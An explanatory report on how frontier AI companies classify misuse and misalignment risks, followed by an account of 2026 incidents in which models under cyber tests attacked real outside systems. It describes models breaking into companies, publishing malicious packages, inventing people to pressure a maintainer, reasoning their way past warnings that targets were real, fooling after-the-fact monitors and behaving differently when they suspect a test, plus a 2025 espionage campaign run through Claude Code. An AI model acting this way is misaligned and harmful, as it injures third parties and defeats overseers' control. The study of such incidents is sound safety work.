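### What the companies have to show before release

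Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all set thresholds, which are mostly levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect that July. OpenAI released the second version of its framework in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

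| Company | Misuse thresholds | Misalignment thresholds | Thresholds for AI that does research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Stealth and awareness of its situation | Speeding up AI development; automating it |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Automated research in key fields, including AI |
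| OpenAI, 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | None | AI self-improvement |

The division between misuse and misalignment is clearest in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. A model reaches the misalignment threshold when it is so good at understanding its situation and getting past basic oversight that the company can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company must then also review high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. This makes sense because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but a misaligned model could do harm inside the company.

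Google DeepMind also considers different evidence for misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it can take into account that a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since a criminal could use that one instead. It does not list this factor for misalignment, but it does consider the model's propensities, meaning how inclined the model is to misbehave. It can accept the risk at the misalignment threshold if the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities. Similar evidence would be hard to use for misuse because, although a company might be able to show that its model isn't inclined to cause harm, it can't show this about all its customers.

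The misalignment threshold is a "tracked" level, the company's term for a risk of significant but not severe harm. Only "critical" levels require a safety case, and the critical levels in this part of the framework depend on how much AI is speeding up or automating AI research. A very deceptive model that was mediocre at research would therefore not reach a critical level for misalignment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a misalignment threshold that depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could meet it in a government department but not in a small business. It also covers sabotage that someone deliberately directed, which many people would call misuse.

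Anthropic plans quite different responses to the two kinds of risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it says it will maintain or improve existing protections, including filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. For misalignment, it promises a public report every three to six months on its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

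The argument about misalignment also relies on less direct evidence. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the company's experience of earlier models and the incentives in training, then turns to its alignment tests. A developer can give a model weapon-making tasks to show that it is unable to help with them, but it is harder to show that a capable model would not commit sabotage if it had the chance.

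Anthropic must explain in its reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, whichever threshold is relevant, but no particular test result automatically blocks a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of concern. The company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The 2025 version listed some behaviors close to misalignment, such as undermining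 safeguards, as research topics without setting thresholds for them.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, fills part of this gap. It treats loss of control as its own risk domain. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, but it also covers some internal use where a model might get around oversight. As at Google DeepMind, internal use comes under review because of concern about the model's own behavior.

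OpenAI has since moved further from treating release as the main checkpoint. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework for doing this. Such documentation would be useful against a model that misbehaves during training, when it may have no outside users.

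At all three companies, most of the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough are employees. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticizes that framework for relying on internal judgment and having limited external accountability. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. So even where a company must present evidence before release, a regulator or a bank like Zonda may have no say in whether that evidence is good enough.

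### Shared safeguards and risks without a threshold

Some safeguards work whether the danger comes from a person or a model. Google DeepMind notes that security measures against the theft of a model's weights also protect against the model copying itself out. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by employees and AI systems, both of which it counts as insiders.

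OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage rather than by risk category. The company contains its models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. Staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and they can do so before knowing whether an employee or a model caused the problem.

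The same tool may still need a different design for each risk. A company trying to detect criminals among its customers can have the model help judge their requests. If the company suspects the model itself of misbehaving, it can't rely on the model's own account of its actions. Developers who hand some of this checking to another AI system must also find out whether they can trust that system.

Shared safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The developer therefore pays at first, although it could recover the money later by raising its prices generally.

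OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Nobody would need to classify an event to apply that rule. The rule would also spread the burden beyond OpenAI, which is obviously in the company's interest.

Many risks have no threshold in these frameworks. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has one for manipulation. None of the three companies has one for ordinary mistakes. Google DeepMind mentions structural risks only as something powerful research models might make worse. A theft of a few million dollars would also be far smaller than the severe or catastrophic harm these frameworks cover.

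A company can have safeguards against a risk even if its framework sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's user terms forbid hacking, for instance, and the company says its other policies address risks outside the framework. But the framework doesn't require Anthropic to show that it has reduced those risks before it releases a model. If Brown's agent came from Anthropic, the company's duty to show beforehand that it had reduced the risk of such a robbery would depend mostly on the scale of the possible harm, and much less on who had the idea.

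### How researchers divide the work

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of all three companies. It divides research into four parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient. These parts are not based mainly on who or what was at fault. Resilience became a separate part in 2026 because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

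The document also rearranges the research for policymakers under seven headings:

- cyber misuse;
- biological and chemical security;
- child safety and image-based abuse;
- mental health and consumer protection;
- AI agents in the economy;
- open-weight models, which anyone can download;
- loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development.

These headings are closer to types of harm, but much of the research under them overlaps. Better evaluations appear under at least five of the seven, and so does monitoring how people and agents use AI across society. A government that funded only loss-of-control research would probably pay for some tools that also help against criminals.

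Other safeguards and research each address mainly one category. For loss of control, the contributors want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. For biological security, they want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help even if a criminal got past every safeguard on the model.

Some AI risks call for action more than further research. For child safety, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In such cases, managers and regulators may most need to act, because researchers have already done much of their part.

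*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* covers what researchers have published, not what they should do next. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, with a cutoff date of July 9, 2025. They took 1,775 on AI ethics from two conferences and 1,780 on AI safety from an existing collection, 35 research labs and individual authors. They used titles and abstracts to identify the risks and remedies in these papers, and assigned each paper up to three detailed categories.

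| Field | Papers | Detailed risk categories | Detailed categories of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 1,775 | 60 | 79 |
| AI safety | 1,780 | 56 | 70 |

The ethics papers deal more with discrimination, injustice and people's inability to challenge automated decisions, while the safety papers deal more with catastrophic risks, attacks on models and technical reliability. Misuse is a growing subject in both fields. The two fields therefore don't correspond to malfunction, misuse and independent agency, so a finding about the gap between them is only indirect evidence about those categories.

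The fields do approach responsibility differently. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mainly treat governance as a way to assign liability and keep people accountable, while safety researchers focus more on making systems reliable. Safety papers also tend to study agents that act autonomously, and ethics papers tend to study harm that arises when people interact with agents. Zonda would want to know both who should answer for Brown's robbery and how to stop the next agent, but ethics researchers might study the first question and safety researchers the second.

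Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how far each paper discussed the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers they could score as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field's approach. None of the papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with robustness against attacks, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

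The word "disengagement" makes the result sound worse than it may be. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a paper gets the same label if it never needed to mention the other field. For example, a mathematician studying how models handle noisy data has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination.

The scores are uncertain too. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, and agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for discussing the other field and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. These changes may have corrected some human errors, but they also mean the higher figures don't come from fully independent judgments. One researcher assigned the categories for the risks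 and remedies, and nobody checked them independently.

Structural risk gets little attention where the fields meet. Only six of the 163 papers discuss whether many AI systems can be unsafe together when each is safe alone. The count doesn't measure how much structural research exists overall, because the project left out economics journals and other places where people might publish it.

### Counting papers, money and staff

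The number of papers on a risk is a poor measure of spending on it. A single interpretability project may need far more computing power than several papers on AI policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, although they think it may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields.

Some funders use these categories directly. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment and controlling AI systems. A researcher who wants to improve identity checks would probably need to apply elsewhere. The fund shows that a category can determine who is eligible for money, but not that calling a problem "misalignment" caused the government to spend more on it.

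Evidence on staffing is even harder to interpret. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the report was right, a reorganization doesn't show that the company had changed how it classified any risk.

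### Has a new category ever changed the fix?

In the 2025 DeepMind paper, the fix for a risk influenced how the risk was categorized. Good evidence that the category can also influence the fix would be a case where a company reclassified a risk from misuse to misalignment, with no new facts about the danger, and then changed a budget, a team or a safeguard. None of the cases below meets that standard, but some come fairly close.

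Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 treated misuse, AI research and misalignment as three separate risks. In 2026, version 3.1 combined AI research with misalignment and at the same time added a procedure for deciding when the risk at the misalignment threshold is acceptable. The company may have merged the headings because it had already decided to use the same procedure for both, which would follow the 2025 paper's logic. It didn't issue a press release with this update, as it had with earlier ones, and the framework's list of changes gives no reason for the merger.

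OpenAI made a clearer change in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks that had thresholds, so it no longer had to assess persuasion against one before each release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead handle persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This changed the safeguards, but persuasion was mainly a misuse problem both before and after. OpenAI also chose the new safeguards as part of the same decision, so the category can't explain them by itself.

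OpenAI made much larger changes in August 2026, when it made its new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs and paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

The "Critical" label mattered in itself, because the existing framework already required safeguards during development at that level. But the attack could have led to the same changes without a threshold. The threshold also measures hacking ability regardless of who decides to use it, so it gave OpenAI a reason to guard against both criminal customers and its own model. The episode is better evidence that a severity rating can trigger safeguards than that classifying a risk as misuse or misalignment can.

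A change in Anthropic's policy on structural risk may be the closest match. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It explained that overall risk depends on many developers, and that a careful company might make the world less safe by stopping while others continued.

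Anthropic thus described a risk as a collective problem and, in the same document, reduced what it promised to do alone. Shah raised a similar worry in his exchange with Krueger, that "structural" sounds as if no particular organization is at fault. But the description may not have caused the change. Anthropic may have wanted more freedom first and found the argument afterwards, or it may have learned more about its competitors. It also added public risk reports, and says it would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

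A risk category has a more definite effect once a company attaches a procedure to it. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that under its earlier policy, once a model passed a certain threshold for AI research, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of misaligned goals. Laws can have a similar effect. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to explain how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The company might have assessed loss of control anyway, but the EU code gave it a reason to do so under that name.

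In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, along with reports on six examples. If an employee records an agent's theft as misalignment, the theft may go through this process and become public. If the employee instead records it as a customer's crime, the obvious response is to ban the customer, and the researchers who could retrain the model may hear about it later or not at all.

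## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test

In 2026, several AI developers had to decide how to describe real break-ins by their own models. Most happened during tests with no outside user, so the companies could blame a faulty test or a misaligned model, and the evidence often supported both explanations.

Many of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the tester gives a model a practice network and asks it to break in and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model to hack, because they want to measure everything the model can do.

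### The victims and the damage

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the breach. Five days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model. At the end of July, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) explained that OpenAI had found more victims than it first reported, including customers of other companies that host AI systems.

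In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September:

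- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, but stopped when it recognized that they were real.
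- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

One outside contractor built all four tests. Anthropic's July account identifies it as Irregular, a security testing firm. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

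In May, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies during another test run by Irregular. This test was apparently misconfigured too, and Gemini reportedly retrieved no data (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta disclosed on August 5 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test and hacked an unnamed organization. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called this an "autonomous attack" in a letter to Meta's chief executive.

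The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident between July 25 and 28. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, so in this case the model did not escape. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a later study for the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way.

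### How the incidents became public

Most of the details come from the organizations responsible for the incidents, which have the full records of what their models did and choose how much to publish. But outsiders often forced them to start disclosing. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then came under heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to publish more. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins in September, about four months after they happened and after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI developers with no known lapse of this kind.

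Outsiders also found two earlier episodes involving OpenAI's agents, one on a German wiki called DSEwiki and one on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Järviniemi and colleagues list the notices OpenAI published about them on September 5 and 11.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looked, so a company that searched less widely could report fewer incidents without having safer models. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search had missed some tests with internet access, so Anthropic found the fourth only in August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

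This leaves about a dozen cases from four developers and one government tester, nearly all involving models that somebody had told to hack something. Anthropic thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, but there are too few cases to estimate how often it would happen there.

### What the companies called them

In this table, the categories and parties are inferences from the words that each organization used.

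| Organization and date | Words used | Category implied | Party it points to | Repair announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | "Unprecedented cyber incident"; "unexpected" behavior | Agency, with a failure of containment | OpenAI, as trainer and tester | Security of research systems, monitoring, alignment training, incident response |
| Anthropic, July and August | Closer to "operational failures"; a "misconfiguration" | Malfunction of the test | Anthropic and its contractor | Better-protected test systems, more monitoring, requirements for outside testers |
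| Anthropic, September | "Biased reasoning" and "recklessness" | Misalignment, as well as a faulty test | Anthropic, as trainer | New tests before release, changes to training |
| UK AISI, August | "Unsanctioned" actions, which its own choices helped to enable | Both | The institute and the model's developer | Tighter internet access, live monitoring, better test design |
| Meta, August | "Misconfiguration" in a third party's test | Malfunction of the test | The contractor | Addressing the problem with the test |
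| Google, September | Models need training "to behave responsibly" | Misalignment | Google, as trainer | Responsible behavior named as a training goal |

"Unexpected" hardly identifies a cause, because engineers can fail to expect either a hole in their own security or a model's decision to use it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company emphasized the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". OpenAI was more specific later, when it put its notice about Hugging Face on a page called "Misalignment Reports and Notices", together with its notices about the wiki and RubyGems.

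Google's description is surprising because news reports traced the break-ins to a contractor's test, and Google could have said only that. Instead, Google's Heather Adkins spoke of the importance of training powerful models well, which is Google's own job (i24NEWS, *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Anthropic changed its description the most. In July it said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In a later statement, quoted by TechSpot, Anthropic mentioned both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned". In September it withdrew the July explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

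This counts against the prediction, drawn from Stone's theory, that companies will choose causal stories that shift blame elsewhere. Anthropic could have blamed a contractor, although TechSpot describes a misunderstanding that also involved Anthropic. But the case is an imperfect counterexample, because Anthropic had agreed to let METR examine the records and question its staff, so a more flattering account might not have lasted long. Anthropic also used the incidents to argue for slowing frontier AI development, and a misaligned model supports that argument better than a badly configured test does.

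### Telling a faulty setup from a misaligned model

A faulty setup is much easier to prove than misalignment. An engineer can quickly check whether a test machine had an internet connection and what the prompt told the model. Finding out why the model attacked a stranger can take weeks of experiments. This could explain why "misconfiguration" tends to appear in first accounts and "misalignment" in later ones, even if nobody is trying to mislead.

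A fault in the test setup doesn't rule out a fault in the model. If a director tells a stuntman that a house is part of a film set and the stuntman smashes its windows, the director is at fault. But if a family runs out screaming and the stuntman carries on, most people would blame him as well. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but a model that stopped at the first sign of real people would also have prevented them.

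Investigators can separate the two causes by giving the same test to different models, or by keeping the same model and correcting what it has been told. If the setup were the only problem, Mythos 5 should have behaved like other models in the same test and stopped once it had the right information. The results mostly did not match these expectations.

| What investigators compared or changed | What to expect if only the setup was at fault | What happened with Mythos 5 |
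|---|---|---|
| Different models in the UK tests | Similar behavior | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, against 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for five other models |
| Added 16 statements that the target and the internet were real | The attack stops | The attack continued in all 25 replays |
| Also added an order not to attack | The attack stops | The attack continued in 3 of 25 replays |
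| Added signs that the internet was real, in Anthropic's test | The attack becomes less likely | The model mentioned the possibility far more often, but attacked about as often |
| Stated outright that the internet was real, in Anthropic's test | The attack stops | The model abandoned its original route every time |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. Five models never did anything similar, which suggests that the open connection alone was not enough to cause the attacks. But the comparison between models is imperfect. A weaker model might have behaved well only because it couldn't find a way to attack. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

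UK AISI also found a fault in its own prompts. In a number of runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. That belief might well encourage a model to break the rules, but in some runs the agent broke them even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

### The British replay

Järviniemi and colleagues reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit its malicious code. AI agents on long tasks work from a written summary of their progress because the full record is too long. The original summary contained misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, who was a real person. The researchers replaced these with neutral words, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another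 AI system simulated the internet, so nobody was in danger.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually told researchers who asked it directly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The clarifications did not change how often it attacked, though this count included preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

An explicit order was much more effective. When the summary included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 replays, whereas the fact that it was about to hurt somebody had made no measurable difference. This could support the setup explanation, since a tester who had written that instruction beforehand might have prevented most of the trouble. UK AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But a developer presumably wants a model to leave strangers alone without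 a separate order for each one.

The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and considered 15 types of argument clearly invalid. In 12% of its answers, for instance, the model treated the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026. They found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. A model that was merely confused should make some mistakes in each direction, so they suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors whatever conclusion lets it finish its task.

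GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other Claude models also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between their answers and their actions mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so part of the finding depends on which question was asked.

### Anthropic's tests of its own models

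Anthropic ran similar experiments on the malicious package incident. It showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1%.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, so, unlike the separate copies, it had a reason to doubt signs of the real internet. A person who trusted the testers might have made the same mistake for a while.

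Anthropic's more convincing test varied the strength of the evidence that the target was real. When extra signs of a real system were added just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

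One of Anthropic's results seems to conflict with the British replay. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the model was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always gave up its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Timing may explain the difference, because Anthropic intervened before the model had committed to its plan, while the British researchers intervened when the attack was well under way.

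Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays, but the figure fell to 40% if the model had taken three more turns after reading the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions outweigh an earlier instruction. This is a problem for a company that relies on written rules to contain its agents, since an agent may take hundreds of turns after reading them.

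The other two models that Anthropic studied closely failed in different ways, even though the tests had the same kind of setup fault. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but almost never questioned its assumption that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a mistake than misalignment, because the model doesn't seem to have known it was acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic still calls the behavior reckless because the model could have checked.

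The internal research model did check whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy. It stopped once it realized its error. In most replays, however, it continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

All this evidence has two weaknesses. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behavior. The replays were also simulations, so a model that said its surroundings were fake was now correct. Anthropic looked for a difference between Mythos 5's internal state and its statements, and found only weak signs of one. The evidence that Mythos 5 discounted warnings is strong, but there is little evidence on whether it was deceiving others or itself.

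### Did the repair match the description?

Anthropic and OpenAI both treated their models' behavior as part of the problem and promised to change training as well as the setup. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, OpenAI said it planned to protect its research systems better, monitor its models' reasoning and centralize its response to incidents. It also promised to work on alignment at each stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of data to later reinforcement learning, and to audit the results more.

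Anthropic says it is fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehavior and adding more alignment training. It also added a pre-release test that resembles the incidents, a badly configured exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. But these changes are based partly on guesswork, because Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the training records.

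Anthropic reclassified the same incidents within weeks, but the dates don't quite support the conclusion that the new label led to the new repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on August 31, before the September assessment. It promised work on alignment while still describing the cause as a misconfiguration. The company evidently didn't need to settle the category before it started on both kinds of repair. The September assessment also rested on new experiments, so the evidence had changed as well as the label.

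UK AISI blamed both the test setup and the model but fixed only the setup, because it had no way to retrain Mythos 5, which belongs to Anthropic. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, monitors tests as they run, and checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their findings to Anthropic, and the two organizations shared records during the investigation. They largely agreed about what had gone wrong, but they had different fixes to make because each could change only what it controlled.

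The Meta and Google cases are weaker evidence. Meta's post was about addressing the contractor's test. This fits the idea that a company that blames the setup repairs only the setup, but Meta could have changed its training without saying so in the post. Google discussed training after a break-in that others blamed on the test. Five organizations are too few to establish a pattern, and among them, whether an organization controlled the model predicts what it repaired at least as well as how it described the break-in.

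Some of the most useful repairs had little to do with how the break-ins were classified. Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop customers from hacking with its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI similarly says that the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. These safeguards against misuse would have worked even though nobody was misusing the models. They didn't help because testers had switched them off or had not applied them to research.

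Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's records afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that everything was simulated also misled them. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior. A company that had called the incident a simple setup fault might never have looked for the weakness in the new monitors.

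### OpenAI's pause and containment rules

OpenAI's first repairs to its setup were not enough. It had already paused some training in August. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, it stopped all training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses.

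OpenAI classified the Hugging Face attack as misalignment but has relied heavily on containment in response. Engineers can disconnect a network in a day, while new training takes much longer and may not work. Containment also protects outsiders when OpenAI doesn't yet know why a model misbehaves. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also supports containment, arguing that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

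A pause clearly sets a developer back and doesn't fix anything by itself, but it gives staff time to find the fault before the next run. OpenAI's later rules on internet access may matter more than its 11 days without training, because the rules have applied to every run since.

### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often models would attack someone outside the task. The figures below show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

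| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

In Anthropic's own simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks newer training environments probably account for the improvement. The September verdict can't have caused it, because the assessment behind that verdict included tests of both newer models.

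It is also uncertain whether the models are better aligned. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might still attack a third party when it doesn't think it is being tested.

OpenAI's figures rose instead, from none for GPT-5.5 to about a third for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet, although Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated when it attacked real people.

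## Harm that a person starts and an AI agent carries out

In other recent attacks, a person wanted the harm and left an AI agent to plan or carry out most of it, whereas nobody outside the companies had asked the models in those tests to attack anything. This is called agentic misuse, but it does not fit entirely under misuse, because the person may have chosen little more than the victim and the agent may have used somebody else's passwords.

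Three questions help to separate the parts of such a case:

- **Who set the goal?**
- **Who chose the means?**
- **Who supplied the access**, meaning the model, its tools, and any passwords or keys that let the agent act?

A burglar who brings his own crowbar decides on the crime, carries it out and supplies the tool, so his case needs no special category. When a person uses an AI agent to cause harm, those three roles are often split among different people, companies or machines.

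### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an operator entered a target, and the group's own software split the attack into small technical jobs for many copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

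Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was somewhere between 1% and 14%. But the break-in presumably wouldn't have happened if that person had refused, so the amount of work a person did is a poor guide to how responsible they were.

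The group set the goal but shared the choice of means with Claude. People decided whether to break in, and Claude worked out how. Anthropic supplied the model, and the group added hacking tools, most of them freely available.

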